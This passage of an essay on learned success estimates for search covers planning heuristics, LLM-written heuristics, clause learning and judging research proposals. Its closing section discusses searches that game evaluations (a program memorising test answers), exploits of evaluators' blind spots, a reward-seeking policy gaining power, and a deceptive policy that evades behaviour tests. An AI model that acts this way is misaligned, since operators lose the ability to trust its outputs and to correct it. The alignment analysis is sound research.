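The practical damage seems limited. In tests with the package *WLPlan* (2024), the colouring separated every pair of training states in seven of the ten competition domains. More powerful versions can even perform worse. When Chen and colleagues coloured pairs of nodes instead of single ones, the number of tasks solved fell from about 491 to 328, because the model overfitted and took longer to compute. A close fit to the training data doesn't reliably predict good planning results either. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) analysed more than a million planning runs and found no strong correlation between training measures and planning results, as one would expect if a search needs only the right order.

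These estimates use a general method, but each domain, such as Spanner or Blocksworld, needs its own trained model. The closest to a universal estimate is a model that takes the domain's description as part of its input. *GADAR* (2026) learns one policy for many domains this way, and cites an earlier system, GOOSE, that trained one heuristic on many domains and tested it on others. Gestrin and Seipp remark that such systems are still rare.

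### Predicting dead ends and impossible movements

A single missed dead end can use up much of a search. In one comparison in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), best-first search ran into dead ends on 18 problems and went through 4,431 states there. A search that proposed subgoals about eight steps ahead ran into dead ends on three problems.

The obvious remedy is to include dead ends in the training data. Aichmüller and colleagues give a fixed penalty to any state with no possible actions. States with many possible actions can also be dead ends, but they don't get this penalty, so the model can learn about them only indirectly, from its estimates for later states.

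Chen and colleagues trained their model only on states along shortest plans, so its training data contained no dead ends. It still solved 73 of the 90 Spanner tasks, while FF and LAMA solved 30 each. A plausible reason is that picking up a spanner lowered the model's estimate more reliably than walking on, so the search collected the spanners before moving. Training only on successes can therefore work when the right action also looks like progress, but it does not help the search avoid a dead end that looks better.

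Robotics uses the prediction more directly. In task and motion planning, a robot first chooses a series of steps, such as opening a cupboard, taking out a pot and putting it on the stove. A motion planner then searches for arm movements that carry out each step without hitting anything. This geometric check is slow, and slowest when no such movement exists, because the usual methods keep trying until they run out of time.

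Yang, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning*, trained a model to predict the probability that the motion planner will succeed, given a series of steps, the goal and the initial scene. Their system generates many different task plans and checks those with the highest predicted probability first. For example, if only one of ten plans is feasible and each failed check takes 20 seconds, checking in random order wastes 90 seconds on average, while a predictor that ranks the feasible plan second reduces this to 20 seconds.

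The predictions, learned from only 150 to 600 training problems, cut total running time by 80% on problems with few possible states and by 10% to 50% on larger ones. *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026) makes a similar prediction for a seven-jointed arm from the points a depth sensor records, without first simplifying the scene into basic shapes.

Of the planning systems described here, these two come closest to Saunders's query. The predictor estimates how likely a particular solver is to solve a particular subproblem, and making one estimate takes far less work than attempting the subproblem.

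### Heuristics written on demand

The strongest competitor to a learned estimate may be a language model that writes a new heuristic for each domain. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the description of a domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, and sample heuristics for two other domains. They asked it 25 times for a heuristic in Python, ran all 25 heuristics on the training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. With DeepSeek R1, this cost about 77 cents per domain.

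The Spanner heuristic assigns the closest unused spanner to each loose nut and adds up the walking, picking up and tightening. It adds a large penalty if a nut is left without a spanner. This penalty acts as a dead-end test, and delete relaxation has no comparable test. The table shows how many tasks each of four heuristics solved in greedy best-first search with 30 minutes per task, out of 90 tasks per domain and 720 in all.

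| Heuristic | Source | Blocksworld | Floortile | Spanner | Transport | All eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | Task description | 27 | 12 | 30 | 41 | 295 |
| Additive | Task description | 44 | 14 | 30 | 51 | 324 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman | Learned for each domain | 72 | 2 | 73 | 28 | 371 |
| DeepSeek R1's code | Written for each domain | 66 | 4 | 70 | 59 | 373 |

The written heuristics tied with the learned ones, although they ran in a slow Python planner built for teaching and the others ran in optimised C++. In Floortile, both were much worse than the automatic heuristics.

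Better models and better feedback have since raised these numbers. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked a language model for a heuristic that lets the planner work without search. In every state the planner can reach by always improving the heuristic's score, some action must improve the score again. A program checks this property on the training tasks. When it finds a state where no action improves the score, it sends that state to the language model so the model can repair the heuristic.

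One counterexample came from Blocksworld. Block 1 was on block 2, block 3 was on block 4, and the goal was to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic estimated four steps. Picking up either block raised the estimate to five, because the heuristic did not account for the block's covered destination until the block was picked up. The repaired version accounts for the blocks being in each other's way from the start and gives six, the true distance, so picking up a block now counts as progress.

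This method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. With its heuristics, the planner solved 623 of 900 tasks by taking only actions that improved the heuristic value. The 2025 method, repeated with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 573 with best-first search, and FF solved 298 in the same Python planner. The planner reached a state with no improving action in only one of 2,700 test runs. The other failed runs ran out of time.

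A language model can prove that a heuristic never overestimates the number of actions left, which ordinary training can't guarantee. A* needs this property to guarantee the shortest plan, and checking examples can't establish it for every task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof in Lean. The proof has to show that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than one.

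For a lift that carries passengers, LeanPlan's heuristic is twice the number of people waiting, plus the number riding, plus the number of other floors the lift has to visit. If two people are waiting on one floor to go to the same destination, and the lift is on a third floor, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. This is exact, because the shortest plan has six actions: move, board, board, move, leave, leave.

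LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of the 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading general-purpose planner. In Spanner it solved 72 tasks to Scorpion's 30, again because of a dead-end test, which here compares the number of usable spanners still within reach with the number of loose nuts. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. In three new, unpublished domains, which the language model couldn't have memorised, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Each heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17 to produce.

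Other groups have extended the approach. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) has a language model write programs that select which parts of a task to simplify, which guarantees that the resulting heuristics never overestimate, without a separate proof. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers planning that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Gestrin and Seipp used language models to evolve heuristics that work across all domains. Their best one adds penalties to FF, for instance when several steps of the relaxed plan change the same thing. It solved 368 of the 720 tasks, 16 more than the best of the 19 existing heuristics.

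### What this does to the case for a universal estimate

The main practical argument for one general estimate was that people otherwise have to invent new rules for each domain. That argument is much weaker if a program can write and even verify such rules in an hour for less than $20. The generated rules also run quickly on an ordinary processor, and a programmer can read them.

All these methods require giving the language model an exact description of the domain. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) obtained good results from tasks written as ordinary Rust code, so the description need not be in a planning language. But somebody has to write it, which is hard to do for a cluttered kitchen recorded by a depth sensor. The feasibility predictors learn from that kind of sensor data.

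The methods also need a set of smaller tasks from the same domain to choose the best of 25 programs or find a counterexample, and an unrepresentative set can mislead. LeanPlan rejected three test tasks in one of the new domains because they violated an assumption that held in all 20 training tasks. A planning domain can supply any number of similar tasks, but a difficult theorem may have no smaller, related problems on which to test a heuristic.

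Written heuristics therefore seem to rival learned ones only in some settings. When many similar tasks share a clear description, writing a heuristic is now at least as good as learning one. A learned estimate keeps its advantage when the input is raw data, and perhaps when each problem is unique, though none of these experiments tests the second case.

### Language models that plan directly

The newest alternative is to ask a language model for a complete plan, without an explicit heuristic or search program. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the formal description of each task and no tools. They created 360 new tasks in eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program.

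| Planner or model | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan. The last column shows the results after Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after this change. It often recognized from the structure alone that a scrambled task was Sokoban or Blocksworld, but it did nearly as well as before in four domains that it never identified. Its results varied a lot by domain. It solved all 45 Spanner tasks but only 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, of which LAMA solved 34.

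On the easier PlanBench tests, the benefit of adding a conventional planner depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks with or without one. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the planner. With it, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the four test sets and more than 90% in the fourth. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 77% to 92% with the planner.

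Gemini 3.1 Pro has been tested on both direct planning and writing heuristics, in the same eight domains and on tasks of similar sizes. It solved 68% of the tasks by planning directly. Search using the heuristics it wrote with the help of counterexamples solved 69%, with a limit of five minutes per task on one processor. Direct planning requires long reasoning on a large cluster for every task, while writing a heuristic took a handful of requests for the whole domain.

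## What a success estimate leaves out

In the experiments on programs, proofs and plans, the learned estimate always worked alongside other components. A policy proposed steps, a checker rejected bad ones, and hand-written rules split problems into parts. Even a perfect estimate couldn't have replaced all of these, because it only scores branches that other components have produced.

### Ideas that nobody has proposed

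In the binary-string problem, every partial solution has the same two continuations, so there is nothing to invent, but a proof can continue with any lemma the prover can write down. One example is the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A direct induction would assume that the first n odd numbers add up to some square k² and try to show that adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives another square. This assumption is too weak because it doesn't rule out k = 5 when n = 3, which would make the next total 25 + 7 = 32, and 32 isn't a square. The proof works once someone proposes the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

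A good estimate could indicate that a prover's first attempt is unlikely to work. It could also give the stronger claim a high score, but only after something had proposed that claim.

In principle, an estimate could also guide the writing of a lemma, since that is itself a search, one symbol at a time. The same was true of the heuristic that produced a list of guesses. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 2 × 10^20 strings of 12 symbols, and a search guided by a perfect estimate would find the right one with at most 600 ratings. But the estimate would have to recognise a useful lemma from its first few symbols, and a model that can do that could serve as a policy for writing lemmas. In practice, most systems use a language model to write the candidates and an estimate to sift them.

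How much a success estimate helps depends on how often the policy writes the necessary lemma. If the policy writes it once in 10,000 tries, and testing each lemma by attempting the proof takes a minute, finding the right one takes about a week on average. With an estimate that can recognise the right lemma and takes a hundredth of a second per candidate, the testing takes under two minutes. But if the policy writes the lemma only once in a trillion tries, testing takes more than 300 years even with the estimate. In Quarry, generating eight decompositions instead of one added more proofs than ranking the eight did.

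Language models seem to fall short in a similar way when they propose research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers published in the same four fields in 2026. The proposals shared the fields' tasks and methods but rarely matched the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. This comparison could undervalue good ideas that people had overlooked. However, when experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, those with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst.

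### What one failure can rule out

When a branch fails, a program can lower its score, but SAT solvers can learn much more from the failure. Suppose a formula includes these three clauses among many others:

(not a or x)

(not x or not d or y)

(not x or not d or not y)

The solver sets a to true, which forces x to be true. It then sets b and c to true, which doesn't affect these clauses, and finally sets d to true. Now the second clause requires y to be true and the third requires y to be false.

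A solver that only backtracks would change d to false and continue. If that also failed, it would change c, set d to true again and reach the same contradiction. With 20 irrelevant variables between a and d instead of two, it could reach that contradiction about a million times.

Clause learning avoids the repetition by tracing the contradiction to its causes. Both requirements on y came from x and d being true, and b and c had nothing to do with it. Every solution must therefore satisfy a new clause:

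(not x or not d)

The solver adds this clause to the formula, returns to the point just after it set a, and sets d to false without guessing. The clause also prunes branches where a is false and x is true for some other reason. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced the technique in their solver GRASP in 1996. MiniSat, the solver in which Hsu and colleagues tested their estimates of bias, uses it too.

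An estimate would have the same effect if it gave a score of zero to every state in which x and d are both true. But this fact is specific to one formula, so a model can't learn it from other formulas. The model would have to derive it from the formula or learn it during the search. Some systems do learn during a search. Aristotle retrains on its own attempts, and LEVER raises its estimate of how much work a goal will take after each failure. These changes make some branches look worse, whereas a learned clause rules out every matching state with certainty after a single failure.

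Clause learning requires a contradiction to trace, and a proof search that runs out of time doesn't have one. Solvers also learn more clauses than they can practically keep, so they have to predict which ones will be useful again. A learned score might help with that prediction.

### When there is no solution

If the checker accepts none of the 20-digit binary strings, a search that checks them one by one has to check all 1,048,576, so trying the most promising branches first saves no work. The search can still save work by choosing which decision to make first.

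Suppose a school has to schedule five lectures. Algebra and biology can each go in any of ten slots. Chemistry, drama and economics have the same teacher, who is free in only two slots, so no timetable is possible. A program that places algebra and biology first tries all 100 combinations of their slots and fails on the other three lectures each time, making 510 placements in all. A program that starts with chemistry tries two slots. In either case, drama must take the other slot and economics has none left, so the program stops after a total of four placements.

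Robert Haralick and Gordon Elliott recommended this approach in 1980 and called it the fail-first principle. A common version chooses the variable with the fewest remaining values, which in this example is one of the three lectures that share a teacher.

A success estimate can help the program choose which lecture to schedule first. Every lecture needs a slot, just as every required subgoal of a proof needs a solution, so the program should start with the lectures most likely to fail relative to the work they take. It can choose the lecture with the lowest chance of success and then try that lecture's most promising slot.

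In 1998, Barbara Smith and Stuart Grant tested a series of rules that put increasing emphasis on failing early, and found that more emphasis didn't reliably reduce the total work. In 2004, Christopher Beck, Patrick Prosser and Richard Wallace found that the important quantity is the total size of the subtree the program has to search before it can reject a bad choice, and that the depth at which it fails is a poor measure of this. They also found that on problems with solutions, a good rule has to balance failing quickly against choosing promising branches. A success estimate is directly relevant only to choosing promising branches.

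An estimate near zero also doesn't prove that no solution exists. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A model might have guessed the result immediately, but the guess wouldn't have proved it. A solver that learns clauses can record them as it goes, and a separate program can check the record as a proof. Some negative results have much shorter proofs, such as the counterexamples that Aristotle looks for when it tries to disprove a goal.

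### Branches that are copies

Suppose a program has to colour a map of ten regions with five colours so that no two neighbours match. Swapping red and blue throughout a partial colouring produces another with the same chance of being completed. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a partial colouring that uses all five has 119 equivalents.

As with the interchangeable balls in Gripper, even a perfect estimate wouldn't help the search avoid these copies. If an imperfect estimate overrates a dead end, the search will probably explore its copies too.

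The program can avoid this by numbering the colours and using a new colour only after it has used all the lower-numbered ones. This loses no solutions, because the colours in any solution can be renumbered to follow the rule. If we ignore the borders between regions, the rule reduces the number of possible colourings from 9,765,625 to 86,472.

A program can also discard a branch if another is at least as good in every respect, a relation called dominance. In the planning domain Spanner, suppose two states differ only in that the worker has an extra usable spanner in the first. The worker can finish any job from the first state that could be finished from the second, so a program that needs only one plan can drop the second. A success estimate might give the two states 0.62 and 0.60, and the search would keep both.

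A model could learn to predict how likely one branch is to succeed if another fails. If the program has searched a branch completely and found no solution, that probability is zero for any symmetric copy of the branch. But 1,000 branches make 499,500 pairs, and a program can't safely discard a branch based on a prediction that might be wrong. General tools can instead detect many symmetries exactly, for example by turning a formula into a graph and finding ways to rearrange its nodes that leave the graph unchanged.

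### Heuristics from relaxed problems

Clause learning, fail-first ordering and symmetry detection all work across many domains, so what a success estimate lacks doesn't have to come from domain-specific rules. Relaxation, another general method, can even produce heuristics.

Relaxing a problem means dropping some of its constraints. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, argues that people discover heuristics by consulting simplified models of this kind. In the sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the usual heuristic is the exact number of moves needed to solve an easier puzzle, where tiles can climb over one another.

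Pearl's other main example is a travelling salesman who has to find the cheapest tour of a set of cities. Suppose he is in city D, has yet to visit P and Q, and must finish in A. The costs are 3 from D to P, 4 from D to Q, 5 from P to A, 6 from P to Q, 7 from Q to A and 8 from D to A. His cheapest route goes from D to Q, P and then A, and costs 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. Now suppose he can return for free to any city he has already visited. He pays 4 to reach Q, returns to D, then pays 3 to reach P and 5 to reach A, for a total of 12. A program can compute this second total quickly even for many cities, and use it to estimate the first.

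The estimate can't be too high, because every real route is also allowed in the relaxed problem. Pearl shows that it has a stronger property as well, known as consistency. If c(n, n′) is the cost of a step from state n to state n′, then

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

If this were false, the salesman could take the step and then follow the best relaxed route from n′, which would be shorter than the supposedly shortest relaxed route from n. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to reconsider a state it has already extended. A learned estimate usually has no such guarantee, and LeanPlan needed a separate proof for each heuristic.

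Relaxation can also prove that a branch is a dead end. If a problem is impossible with some constraints removed, it is also impossible with all of them in place. In the timetable example, a program could prove that there is no solution by considering only the three lectures that share a teacher, and it wouldn't need any training data.

Relaxation may drop the constraint that makes a problem hard, as delete relaxation does when it lets a worker reuse a single-use spanner. A learned estimate can reflect all the constraints, along with the solver's strengths and weaknesses. It can also be learned from camera images or other raw data, where nobody has listed the constraints. Relaxed costs also don't help when all solutions have the same cost. Every 20-digit string with five digits left to fill in is five steps from the end, whether or not any of its completions is correct.

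A person or program also has to choose which constraints to drop. Pearl points out that a relaxed problem isn't always easier. Letting tiles jump diagonally in the sliding puzzle shortens some solutions, but gives the program more moves to consider in each position. He outlines a program that would systematically refine and delete constraints until the remaining problem nearly splits into independent parts.

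John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, sees relaxation as part of how people solve unfamiliar problems. Someone planning a trip to the shops might first look only for a free hour in the calendar, then choose a shop that fits. Wentworth notes that such heuristics depend more on circumstances than on the goal. A busy person could plan a workout or a holiday the same way.

In this example the relaxed problem provides a score and a first draft of the plan, which is part of what a success estimate leaves out. The two methods could also work together. The shopper starts with the calendar because free time is harder to find than petrol or an open shop, and a model could learn to predict which constraint is most likely to cause trouble.

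### When success is a matter of judgement

Many tasks, unlike those discussed so far, have no checker that can recognise a solution. For instance, no program can check whether a research proposal is good, and carrying out the research may take a year. A model can still learn to predict what experts will think of the proposal, but its success estimate is then an estimate of whether they will approve of it.

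*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models make this kind of prediction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

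Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. A search for a research plan would mostly involve choosing between proposals for the same question.

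Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers. In the comments on the paper, one reader objected that the test didn't allow enough resources for a considered opinion.

Small differences in accuracy matter when a search makes several choices in a row. Suppose a program chooses among eight proposals by running a three-round knockout tournament. If the best proposal wins each comparison 60% of the time, it wins the tournament 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. At 77% per comparison, it wins the tournament 46% of the time. Real choices would often be harder than those in TASTE, which left out close comparisons.

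Models may be better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments beat a human expert baseline. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Training on human decisions may help. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to judge pitches for management research, and on average the models barely beat chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. But as with rollouts, the labels determine what a model learns to predict. These models learned to predict what journals publish, which may differ from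 what is true or useful.

A success estimate can also depend on how the question is worded. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. Unstable scores slow down a search that has an exact checker, and they can change which answer a search returns if it has none.

### Answers that pass for the wrong reasons

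When Saunders made his proposal in the 2018 exchange, he warned that learning heuristics imperfectly might cause alignment problems unless the "aligned search problem" was also solved. An AI system is aligned, in Christiano's sense, if it is trying to do what its operators want. Aligned search is difficult because a powerful search looks for whatever passes its evaluation, and an answer can pass for reasons the operators wouldn't endorse.

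A search for a program that sorts lists might test each candidate on three example lists. One candidate sorts any list, while another stores the three correct answers and returns nothing for other inputs. Both are certain to pass, so a perfect estimate of the chance of passing is 1 for both. More training data wouldn't help the estimator distinguish them, because both get the same label.

A bad answer can even score higher than a good one. Suppose experts judge research proposals, and one candidate in 1,000 is good. The experts accept 90% of the good ones. One candidate in a million is worthless but exploits a blind spot, perhaps with a false argument that everyone finds convincing, and the experts always accept it. They reject everything else. If someone submits candidates at random, only about one acceptance in 900 will be a mistake. But a search that ranks candidates by their chance of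 acceptance will put the worthless ones first, at 100%, ahead of the good ones at 90%. The more accurately it estimates that chance, the more reliably it will do this. The overrated dead ends discussed earlier only wasted time, because an exact checker eventually rejected them, whereas here the evaluation itself accepts the wrong answer.

Christiano raised the same possibility in the 2018 discussion. He wrote that if amplification has to rely on a brute-force search for some solutions, the search may turn up an attack on the process that evaluates them. This may be why Saunders worried about imperfect heuristics. A system that can't learn the heuristics people use to reach good answers may have to make up for them with more search, which would make it more likely to find such an attack.

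In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano imagines a box that takes any program for scoring strings of n digits and finds the string with the highest score, using only n times the compute needed to score one string. A perfect estimate would provide about the same ability, since a program with a SAT oracle needs at most n + 1 queries to find a solution. The box makes it easy to build a powerful but unaligned system. First, the box finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward signal. Then it finds a policy that would earn a high reward according to those predictions. Such a policy might gain power and influence to secure the reward, even if its operators wanted something else. Christiano asks whether anyone could use the same box to build an equally capable aligned system. He thinks a clear proof that this is impossible would also be useful.

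Part of the answer may be to use search to test its own results. In the discussion of *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano suggests having the box look for any input on which a policy behaves badly. If it finds one, the operators don't run the policy, so at worst the system does nothing. This depends on a reliable test for bad behaviour. One commenter objected that a deceptive policy might behave differently on exactly the inputs where the test works. Christiano replied that if the operators couldn't recognise bad behaviour on a given input, they would already be in trouble when choosing what to reward.

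A stronger evaluation would also help. Christiano noted in 2018 that the process that judges solutions can be much larger than the search that finds them, but it is an open question whether amplification can make that process secure enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, is working on another approach that looks inside the model. Its research plan includes mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the sorting example, such a tool would have to detect that one program compares the numbers in the list while the other looks up a stored answer, a difference that isn't in the record of which programs passed.
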